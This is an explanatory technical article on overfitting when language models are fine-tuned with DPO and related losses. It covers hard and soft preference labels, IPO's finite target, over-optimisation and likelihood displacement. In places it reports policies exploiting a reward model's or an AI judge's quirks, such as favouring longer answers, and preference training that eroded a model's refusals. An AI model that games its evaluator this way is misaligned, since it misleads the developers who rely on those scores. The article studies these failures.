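# Overfitting to fixed preference labels when fine-tuning language models, and whether soft labels or fresh responses help

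## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what overfitting means here

Preference fine-tuning, a late stage in training a language model, shifts the model towards responses that people like better. By then the model already writes fluent text, and its developers have usually trained it on sample answers. The training data is a large set of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Their paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate model to score responses.

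Most preference datasets record only which of two responses was preferred. Training on a fixed set of these labels can change the model much more than the labels justify. Researchers call this overfitting, but they use the word for several different problems.

### How a divided opinion becomes a label

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate disagreement over length. Response A explains in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference, while response B lists factors to consider in 356 words. For illustration, we assume that 70% of people would choose A.

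Developers collect such judgements in several ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each step chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking was split into all its possible pairs. The annotator, meaning whoever or whatever judges the pair, can also be a language model or a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to score each response.

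Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the true preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A. The recorded label is one random draw from that probability. With a single annotator, the necklace pair has a 70% chance of being recorded as a win for A, and that entry would look the same as one for a pair on which 99 people in 100 agree. A majority vote makes the label more likely to match the larger group's preference: A would win 78% of the time with three independent annotators and 84% with five. But the label still wouldn't show that 30% of people prefer B.

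Contested pairs are common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better response on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, after excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair split labellers in the same proportion, that agreement rate would imply a split of about 84 to 16.

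A hard label records the judgement as 0 or 1. A soft label is an estimate p, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the first response would win; for the necklace pair the ideal value is 0.7. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes p to be the fraction of annotators who preferred a response. This is natural but requires several annotators per pair, and one dataset the paper uses originally had a single annotator for most comparisons. Very small panels help only a little, since two people can only produce estimates of 0, 0.5 or 1. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares pools of two annotators, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided the "majority" label on about half the corpus.

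### From the label to the DPO loss

DPO rests on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt a hidden reward r(y), and the probability of a win depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds. A 70/30 split corresponds to a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, a 99/1 split to about 4.6, and a unanimous preference to an infinite difference. Because the model gives each response a single reward, it cannot represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

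A model that simply chased reward could drift into strange text, so developers tie it to its starting point. Write π for the policy, the language model in training seen as a distribution over responses, and π₀ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term, the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The older method for this goal, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses its scores to train the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed algebraically that both steps can be avoided.

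Flip the sign of the objective and divide by β. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β over the policy's responses. Next, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise equals KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model reweighted towards high reward.

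Nobody can compute Z, because it runs over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

and A and B answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains, with π now standing for whatever policy is in training, is

r(A) − r(B) = βh, where h = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))

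The quantity h is the log-ratio gap: how much more the policy favours A over B than the reference model does, in log-probability. The product βh is the margin, the difference in reward that the policy implicitly assigns to the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model the policy's implied probability that A wins is σ(βh). DPO picks the policy that makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the dataset,

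−log σ(βh)

where h always compares the recorded winner with the recorded loser.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so h is 0 and the implied probability is one half. A margin of 0.85 would match the true 70/30 split. With β at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, that margin requires h to be about 8.5, which multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by about 4,800 relative to the reference model. Small changes in the probability of each word or word fragment can produce a factor this large, because they multiply across the whole response.

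Training on the hard label keeps pushing the margin βh past that point. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −β(1 − σ(βh)). The factor 1 − σ(βh) is 0.3 at a margin of 0.85 and 0.01 at 4.6, but it never reaches zero, so increasing h always lowers the loss further.

The logistic loss makes the margin grow without limit only when every recorded label for a pair favors the same response. Suppose a hundred people had judged the necklace pair and the dataset had kept all their verdicts. With seventy labels pulling h up and thirty pulling it down, the average loss would be lowest where σ(βh) equals 0.7. A soft label of 0.7 has the same effect because it weights the two directions by 0.7 and 0.3.

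Results on reward models give some reason to doubt that a real model would recover the split by averaging over similar pairs, even though it has to fit thousands of pairs with shared parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models once on majority labels and once on each annotator's verdict separately. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, training on individual verdicts lowered the average predicted probability for the favoured response from 0.79 to 0.67, but the models still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones.

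### Where the responses come from, and who keeps score

Offline data are preference pairs that developers collect before training and never update. In the basic DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses, but researchers often reuse public datasets instead. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues, each ending with a pair of responses generated by an unknown language model. Even when the reference model generated both responses, the policy changes during training and may eventually produce responses like them very rarely.

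On-policy responses come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a training step on that choice before the cycle repeats. Other methods collect a whole batch of new responses before each round of training. Bai and colleagues updated their human feedback and models roughly once a week.

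Researchers usually compare the resulting models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. The win rate depends heavily on the judge. In one test, Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness.

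### Three problems called overfitting

**An optimum unconstrained by the reference model.** Azar and colleagues show that when everyone judges a pair the same way, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. The same can happen with a true preference of 0.8, which can easily look like 1 when only a few judgements are available. The necklace pair, recorded once as a win for A, is such a case. DPO has no separate KL term to prevent this. The constraint enters only "implicitly", as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, through the reference model's place in h. This argument concerns the result of unlimited training. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the damage, and they suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection because, in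 practice, it never fits the infinite values. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives h a finite target.

**Quality can fall on new prompts while the training loss improves.** This stage of training is known as over-optimisation, and to detect it researchers have to save the policy at intervals and have its responses to unseen prompts judged. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline late in one of their DPO runs and left open whether over-optimisation was the cause. A growing margin on the necklace pair does not prove that answers to other prompts are getting worse, and those answers can get worse while every margin stays finite. Loss on held-out data does not reliably track quality either. When OpenAI's researchers trained models on demonstrations for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the validation loss began to worsen after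 one pass through the data, yet further passes improved human ratings.

**Learning mistaken labels.** An annotator who misreads the question or clicks the wrong button produces a wrong label, and a model with enough capacity can memorise it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement caused by such mistakes noise, and disagreement caused by people's own beliefs and experience signal. Someone who prefers the long necklace answer has made no mistake. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement in their two datasets reflected individual taste rather than annotator error; verbosity, complexity, unclear prompts and similar factors played a part in over 75% of it. In training, a mistaken label pushes h in the wrong direction, while a hard label for A on the necklace pair pushes h in the right direction but too far.

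Exploiting a flawed judge is a different failure, although it can look similar on a graph. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other because the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors.

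Human and language-model judges have exploitable habits too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that evaluation by the same pool of people will not expose this. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 the simpler of their two evaluation questions, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A policy trained on such a judge's preferences might give longer and longer answers to the necklace question. It could do the same consistently on new prompts while its win rate rose, and more verdicts from the same judge would only reinforce the habit.

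Developers can try to reduce overfitting to a fixed set of hard labels in three ways. They can change the loss so that h has a finite target even when the label is 1. They can change the label, replacing the 1 on the necklace pair with an estimate such as 0.7. Or they can change the responses by having the policy write new answers to the prompt during training for an annotator to judge.

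## A three-response example in which DPO ignores its reference model

Azar and colleagues argued for a finite target using examples small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. The smallest have two or three possible responses and no prompt. In these examples, β has no effect on the policy. The evidence is less clear on how far a language model moves in the same direction during a limited training run.

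### Why β drops out

The best policy reweights the reference model by exp(r/β). For two responses A and B, that means

π*(B)/π*(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β)

A larger β shrinks the exponent and brings the ratio back towards the reference model's. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, so the difference in reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the reference model writes A and B equally often. The best policy then writes A 53% of the time at β = 10, 80% of the time at β = 1, and almost always at β = 0.1.

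When everyone prefers A to B, the difference in reward is infinite. Dividing it by any β leaves it infinite, so the exponential is zero and the best policy never writes B. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the logistic loss is lowest where the predicted margin equals the log-odds of the true preference.

The labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B but the dataset holds a single vote, there is an 80% chance that the vote goes to A and the DPO optimum never writes B. There is a 20% chance that the vote goes to B and the optimum never writes A, the response that most people prefer. Collecting more votes makes unanimity less likely, but only slowly. Three voters will all choose A 51% of the time, five voters 33% and ten voters 11%.

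Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to the function that DPO's objective applies to preference probabilities. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where p is the probability that the policy's response beats one from the source that supplied the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, even though the second change affects only nine comparisons in a thousand. Because Ψ has no upper bound, the gain as p approaches 1 can outweigh any fixed KL penalty.

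*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats Azar and colleagues' point that DPO loses the protection that a separate reward model provides. The paper also studies IPO with responses generated during training.

### Three responses and three verdicts

To test whether training reaches these extremes, Azar and colleagues ran both losses on a bandit problem, a choice among fixed options with no prompt. The policy had three adjustable numbers, one for each of the responses a, b and c, and a softmax turned them into probabilities. The first dataset, D1, contained one preference label per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c.

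They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01. Each step used nine verdicts drawn with replacement from the three, so training used each verdict 54,000 times on average. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds and found very little variation. At every β they tried, the DPO policy ended up always choosing a. The IPO policy stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

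Collecting one verdict per pair usually produces a dataset like D1. Three verdicts have eight possible combinations. Six rank the responses from best to worst, as D1 does, and the other two form a cycle. If the annotators had tossed coins, they would have produced a ranking three times out of four, and the DPO optimum would then have put all its probability on the top-ranked response. If the verdicts form a cycle, they cancel, and the optimum stays at the reference model.

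In a second experiment, response c never won a comparison. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of possible responses will contain many that appear once and lose. They report that DPO drove the probability of c to zero at every β, while under IPO it fell only gradually as β decreased.

The dataset printed in their paper, D3, cannot produce that result. It contains two verdicts, one in which a beat b and one in which b beat a, and none involving c. The DPO loss on D3 depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b, so it puts no gradient on c's number, and the two verdicts cancel each other. If all three responses started with equal probabilities, c would stay at about a third. The accompanying text lists only the comparison between a and c as missing, so the dataset they used may have included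 a loss by c to b. One such loss would be enough to produce the result, because the verdicts on a and b would still cancel, nothing would oppose the growing gap between b and c, and c would fall towards zero whatever the value of β. The claim about responses that never win therefore follows from the mathematics, but the published experiment is poor evidence for it.

A larger test in the appendix is more convincing. Azar and colleagues took 1,000 responses and made the annotators indifferent between them, so the uniform reference model was already optimal. They then sampled 1,000 comparisons and chose each winner at random. Each response appears in two comparisons on average, and by chance roughly 23% of responses will appear only as losers and another 23% only as winners. After 60 passes through this data, the DPO policy was far from uniform even with a large β. At the lower values of β,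 the probability of some responses fell to about e^−57. IPO's policy was also far from uniform at low β, but it became nearly uniform as β increased.

Any movement away from the reference model is an error here, so the test favours whichever method moves least. In a variant with 100 responses, the problem shrank with more data. Both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of verdicts rose from 100 to 1,000, although IPO needed only a fraction of the verdicts that DPO did.

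### How IPO gets a finite target

IPO starts from the same general objective and sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward for a response is now simply its average chance of beating a response from the data source, written p(A ≻ μ), where μ is that source. No reward can exceed 1. The formula for the best policy still applies, and taking logarithms gives

h = (p(A ≻ μ) − p(B ≻ μ)) / β

so h can never exceed 1/β.

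Nobody knows these averages, but Azar and colleagues prove that single verdicts can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Minimising the average of (h − I/β)² leads to the same policy as using the true averages, provided the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Each recorded verdict supplies two terms. With the winner first, the term is (h − 1/β)². With the loser first, the gap changes sign and I is 0, which leaves h². Half their sum equals

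(h − 1/(2β))²

plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This is the IPO loss, and its target of 1/(2β) lies halfway between 0 and 1/β. If training pushes h beyond the target, the loss goes up again and the gradient pulls h back.

With only two responses and a uniform reference model, if A always beats B, A's average chance of winning against a random draw is 3/4, because half the draws are A itself and count as a coin toss. B's average chance is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so h = 0.5/β and the best policy writes A with probability σ(0.5/β). That is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. IPO therefore lets β control the policy again, but a developer who chooses a small β can still get a policy almost as one-sided as DPO's.

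If a dataset recorded very many votes on a pair, each loss would settle at the margin shown here, where the margin is βh:

| Share of votes for A | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 (including any single vote) | infinite | 0.50 |

The bottom row applies to most preference data. A single vote gives IPO a margin of 0.5 whether the true preference is 0.7 or 0.99, so the loss limits the damage from a hard label but doesn't recover the information that the label leaves out. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites IPO as a classification problem in which every recorded winner gets the same soft label, σ(1/2), or about 0.62. That label is somewhat too low for the necklace pair from the previous section, where we assumed that 70% of people prefer the short answer, and far too low for a pair on which 99% of people agree.

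The targets can also conflict. On D1, IPO has the same target, 1/(2β), for the gaps between a and b, b and c, and a and c. The first two gaps add up to the third, so no policy can meet all three targets. The best compromise is a gap of 1/(3β) between neighbours in the ranking. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, a, b and c get probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, they get about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001.

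### How far a real run goes

No training run reaches an infinite gap, and progress towards it slows because the DPO loss flattens as the gap grows. For a two-response policy trained by plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the margin soon grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the margin, roughly enough to raise the implied probability from 99% to 99.9%.

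Adam weakens this slowdown. It divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the steps shrink less than the gradient does. Azar and colleagues used Adam and trained the policy on each verdict tens of thousands of times. Those choices are sensible for finding out where a loss eventually leads, but they don't show where a language model will be after a few passes through its data.

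The optimum in this example is the same whatever β is, but β still has some influence on DPO in a run of limited length. If two runs both stop when the margin reaches 7, h is 70 in the run with β = 0.1 and 7 in the run with β = 1. Before the optimum, the number of steps, the learning rate, the optimiser and β together determine how far the policy has moved.

However, updating a language model on one pair can also widen the gap on thousands of others, so h may become large after training on each label only a few times.

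In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) build these limits into their theory. They treat early stopping as a constraint that keeps the model's parameters within some distance of where they started, and they assume that h stays within a fixed range. Their bound on the distance between the trained policy and the ideal one then depends on the loss's curvature, which is how sharply it bends around its lowest point.

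Curvature matters because a flat loss barely distinguishes between very different policies. The DPO loss is about 0.0009 at a margin of 7 and about 0.0001 at a margin of 9. With β = 0.1, those margins correspond to values of h that differ by 20, which changes the odds of writing one response over the other by a factor of nearly 500 million. The curvature of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the range of h grows, and the guarantee weakens with it. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a policy that overshoots the target by a given amount always incurs the same loss.

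### The squared loss in language models

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. Their model was a T5 with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on human summaries. They trained it for 20,000 steps in batches of 32 pairs, and at regular intervals they had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. They tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss gave similar results at all three values, and they reported its results at 0.5.

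Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first, and the judge's preference for the new summaries peaked at around 2,000 steps with each. It then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed fairly stable with the squared loss for the rest of the run.

The measured gaps fit the explanation. On the last batch, the average h was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. A gap of 73 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about 6 × 10³¹ relative to the reference model, while a gap of 4.7 multiplies them by a little over 100. At β = 0.1, the DPO gap corresponds to a margin of 7.3 and an implied probability of 99.93%, a level of confidence that few pairs of summaries can justify. The curvature measured at those gaps was 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss.

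Agarwal and colleagues also tested each loss without the reference model, so that h compared only the policy's own log-probabilities for the two responses. With the logistic loss, the final gap was 72.9 without the reference model and 73.2 with it, so including the reference model in the DPO loss did almost nothing to limit the gap's growth. This is the closest language-model counterpart to the bandit result. With the squared loss, keeping the reference model produced consistently better summaries.

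However, IPO didn't reach its target exactly. This study used the squared loss (βh − 1)², which puts the target for h at 1/β, twice the value in the original formula. At β = 0.5 the target is 2, so if the reported average of 4.7 comes from the same setting, the policy reached more than twice the target. A finite target doesn't guarantee that a network with shared parameters will reach it on each pair.

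Neither loss controls the probability of an individual response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits only the ratio between winner and loser. If the winner becomes e^10 times less likely and the loser e^15 times less likely, h is 5, the same as if the winner had held steady and the loser had become e^5 times less likely. In the first case, the probability lost by both has gone to responses that nobody has judged. Azar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their appendix. When the data cover only two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss, because nothing fixes the probability of the third.

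This happened in the summarisation runs. Under the logistic loss, the probabilities of winning and losing summaries both fell steeply, with the losers falling faster. Under the squared loss, both fell mildly. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the steep fall caused the collapse in quality, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Their results also come from one small model on one task, with a judge prompted to prefer very short summaries. The appendix lists a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, so these runs were apparently not plain DPO and IPO. If the penalty did apply to the logistic runs, it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

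Other comparisons are less favourable to IPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and IPO as members of a family of losses and reruns the bandit example with several of them. The squared loss and others that flatten out quickly or turn upwards kept the policy closer to the reference model, as Azar and colleagues had argued. But in a controlled test of quality against distance from the reference model, the losses performed similarly once Tang and colleagues had tuned β for each. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the distance grew. The losses also performed similarly on a language-model summarisation task. A finite target changes which β works best, but on this evidence it doesn't remove over-optimisation.

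Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned more thoroughly. They compared eight losses, including DPO and IPO, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Many of the advantages over DPO claimed in earlier papers disappeared, and every alternative either matched DPO or did worse.

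Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, got a worse result for IPO on the same kind of summarisation data that Agarwal and colleagues had used. Rho's method, MADPO, uses a reward model to estimate how clear each preference is and weights the pair accordingly. Rho fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tuned β between 0.01 and 0.1, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO, but only by 31 to 35 points against DPO. Rho didn't report a direct comparison of IPO and DPO, so IPO's deficit is inferred from these two results.

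Rho blames IPO's uniform target, which raises the margin on close pairs and holds it down on clear ones. The target's size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since at β = 0.01 the target for h is 50, far above where the IPO runs of Agarwal and colleagues ended. Treating all pairs alike is a more likely cause, although results from a single model and task aren't enough to confirm it.

Training length may explain much of the disagreement. Rho made one pass through 97,712 pairs, while Agarwal and colleagues processed 640,000, counting repeats, and their DPO run peaked after about 64,000. The models and learning rates differ too much for a close comparison, but a run as short as Rho's may end before DPO has had much time to deteriorate. IPO's target is meant to prevent that deterioration, so a developer who saves the model regularly and stops DPO at its peak has less to gain from IPO than one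 who keeps training past it.

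## Language models trained too long on a fixed dataset

Agarwal and colleagues saw the quality of one small summarisation model collapse under the logistic loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had already found a similar decline across three model sizes and three losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each of their runs made a single pass through the data, and quality often peaked in the first quarter of that pass, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain the decline.

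### Win rate rises, then falls

Their policies were open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on TL;DR, the Reddit data that Agarwal and colleagues also used, and then trained it on about 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − βh). This loss falls linearly until βh reaches 1 and is zero from then on. They used seven values of β, which the text of the paper doesn't list. Smaller values let the policy move further from the reference model.

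GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset. At this sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the shape of the curves is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

Under all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The runs that moved furthest from the reference model reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of the data, or roughly 180 training steps, shortly after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. After that, their KL divergence kept growing while their win rate dropped. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

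The smallest Pythia model moved furthest from its reference model and began to deteriorate almost at once. Models trained with IPO deteriorated less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest showed little or no decline. That supports Azar and colleagues' case for a finite target. But SLiC performed much like DPO even though its loss for a pair falls to zero once the pair's margin reaches 1, so over-optimisation doesn't require a loss whose optimum is infinite. If β is small, h can already be large when the margin reaches 1.

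The shape of these curves was familiar from reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold" reward model play the part of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then tracked the gold score while they optimised a policy against the second model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

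R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Rafailov and colleagues put win rates in place of the gold score and found that the formula halved the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, though, so the data support a hump without favouring this particular formula.

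Longer summaries account for some of the effect. The log-ratios of the weaker models tracked the length of their summaries more closely, which suggests that a model with little capacity learns simple features of the preferred responses first. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rate still rose and then fell.

### Probability leaves both responses

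Training can widen h while the preferred response becomes less likely, as in the summarisation runs of Agarwal and colleagues. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

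They produced both kinds using a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

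The cause lies in how a model scores the next token (a word or word fragment). It multiplies an internal vector representing the text so far by a fixed vector for each candidate token. Training the model to favor "No" over "Never" shifts the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favour "Yes", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives 0.5, so training shifts the model's internal number upwards. A shift of 0.5 changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Never" by −0.75. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but only the score of "Yes" rises. The same thing happens with real vectors, which have thousands of components, when the two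 responses share most of their meaning and the subtraction cancels it.

Fine-tuning on preference pairs can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal vectors were for the two responses. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. Their experiments with one-word responses gave similar results with IPO, even though IPO sets a finite target for the margin between the two responses.

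The dataset doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues studied this with a small recurrent network trained to make three choices in a row, each among three options. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on one preference between two of them, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few sequences that never appeared in the data. Its distribution varied between repeated DPO runs. Training on one preference is an extreme case, but a language model's preference dataset also covers only a tiny fraction of the texts the model could write.

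Some displacement is harmless and may even be necessary. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own output. Their average log-ratio is then roughly −KL(π₀‖π), which is zero at the start and can only become negative as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against this decline and again found a hump. Win rate rose while the preferred responses lost a little probability, then fell as they lost more.

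### Why the reference model loses its hold

The DPO loss does restrain the policy at first. Near h = 0 it is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term increases h, and the squared term limits that increase. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines when the squared term works like a KL penalty. If the current policy generates the responses, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so reducing one reduces the other.

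With offline data, the gradient of the squared term matches that of the KL penalty only near the start of training. After that, the squared term restrains the policy on responses the reference model tended to write, but leaves it free to drift towards responses that model would rarely write. It can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Nguyen and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients in a choice among four options. The directions agreed closely when β was large, but the agreement fell quickly as β shrank. At some settings, the squared term pushed partly against the KL penalty.

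This also helps explain why IPO can over-optimise. IPO's loss is already quadratic, so the approximation above is exact and its resistance does not weaken as h grows. But IPO still applies that resistance to responses from a fixed dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference model to write its two responses, so pairs that the policy would no longer produce count for less. They cap this weight so that a few pairs don't dominate. They report less over-optimisation than with earlier remedies, especially at small β. However, weighting doesn't add judgements on responses missing from the dataset. In theory, the method matches training on new responses only if the reference model could have written everything that the policy writes.

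Theorists still considered the problem unsolved in early 2026. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that some variants of DPO already have guarantees against over-optimisation, and proposes PEPO as one that works without knowledge of the distribution that produced the data. PEPO trains several lightweight policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically, giving little credit to responses whose quality the data leave uncertain.

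### Signs that training has gone too far

Neither the probability of the preferred responses nor their lead over the rejected ones works well for identifying the peak at which a developer should stop training. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. One of their two datasets was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

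The best policies had intermediate probabilities for preferred responses and intermediate gaps between preferred and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO runs with very wide gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly half a pass through the data. This decline came later than in the Pythia runs, but the models, datasets and learning rates all differed.

Shi and colleagues found a better signal in the entropy of the next-token distribution, calculated over the ten most likely tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the ten are about equally likely. Under DPO and IPO, it rose early in training as the tokens of the preferred responses lost some of their lead over other tokens. The output became more varied and the win probability improved. Entropy then began to fall, often just as win probability peaked. Shi and colleagues attribute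 the fall to the policy concentrating on other tokens, which had by then overtaken those of the preferred responses.

With the hinge loss, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the policy increasingly picked unlikely tokens. It may then, for instance, switch languages in the middle of an answer. A developer would therefore need to track both quantities, which is easy because neither requires a judge. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but they leave open how to set it for a new model.

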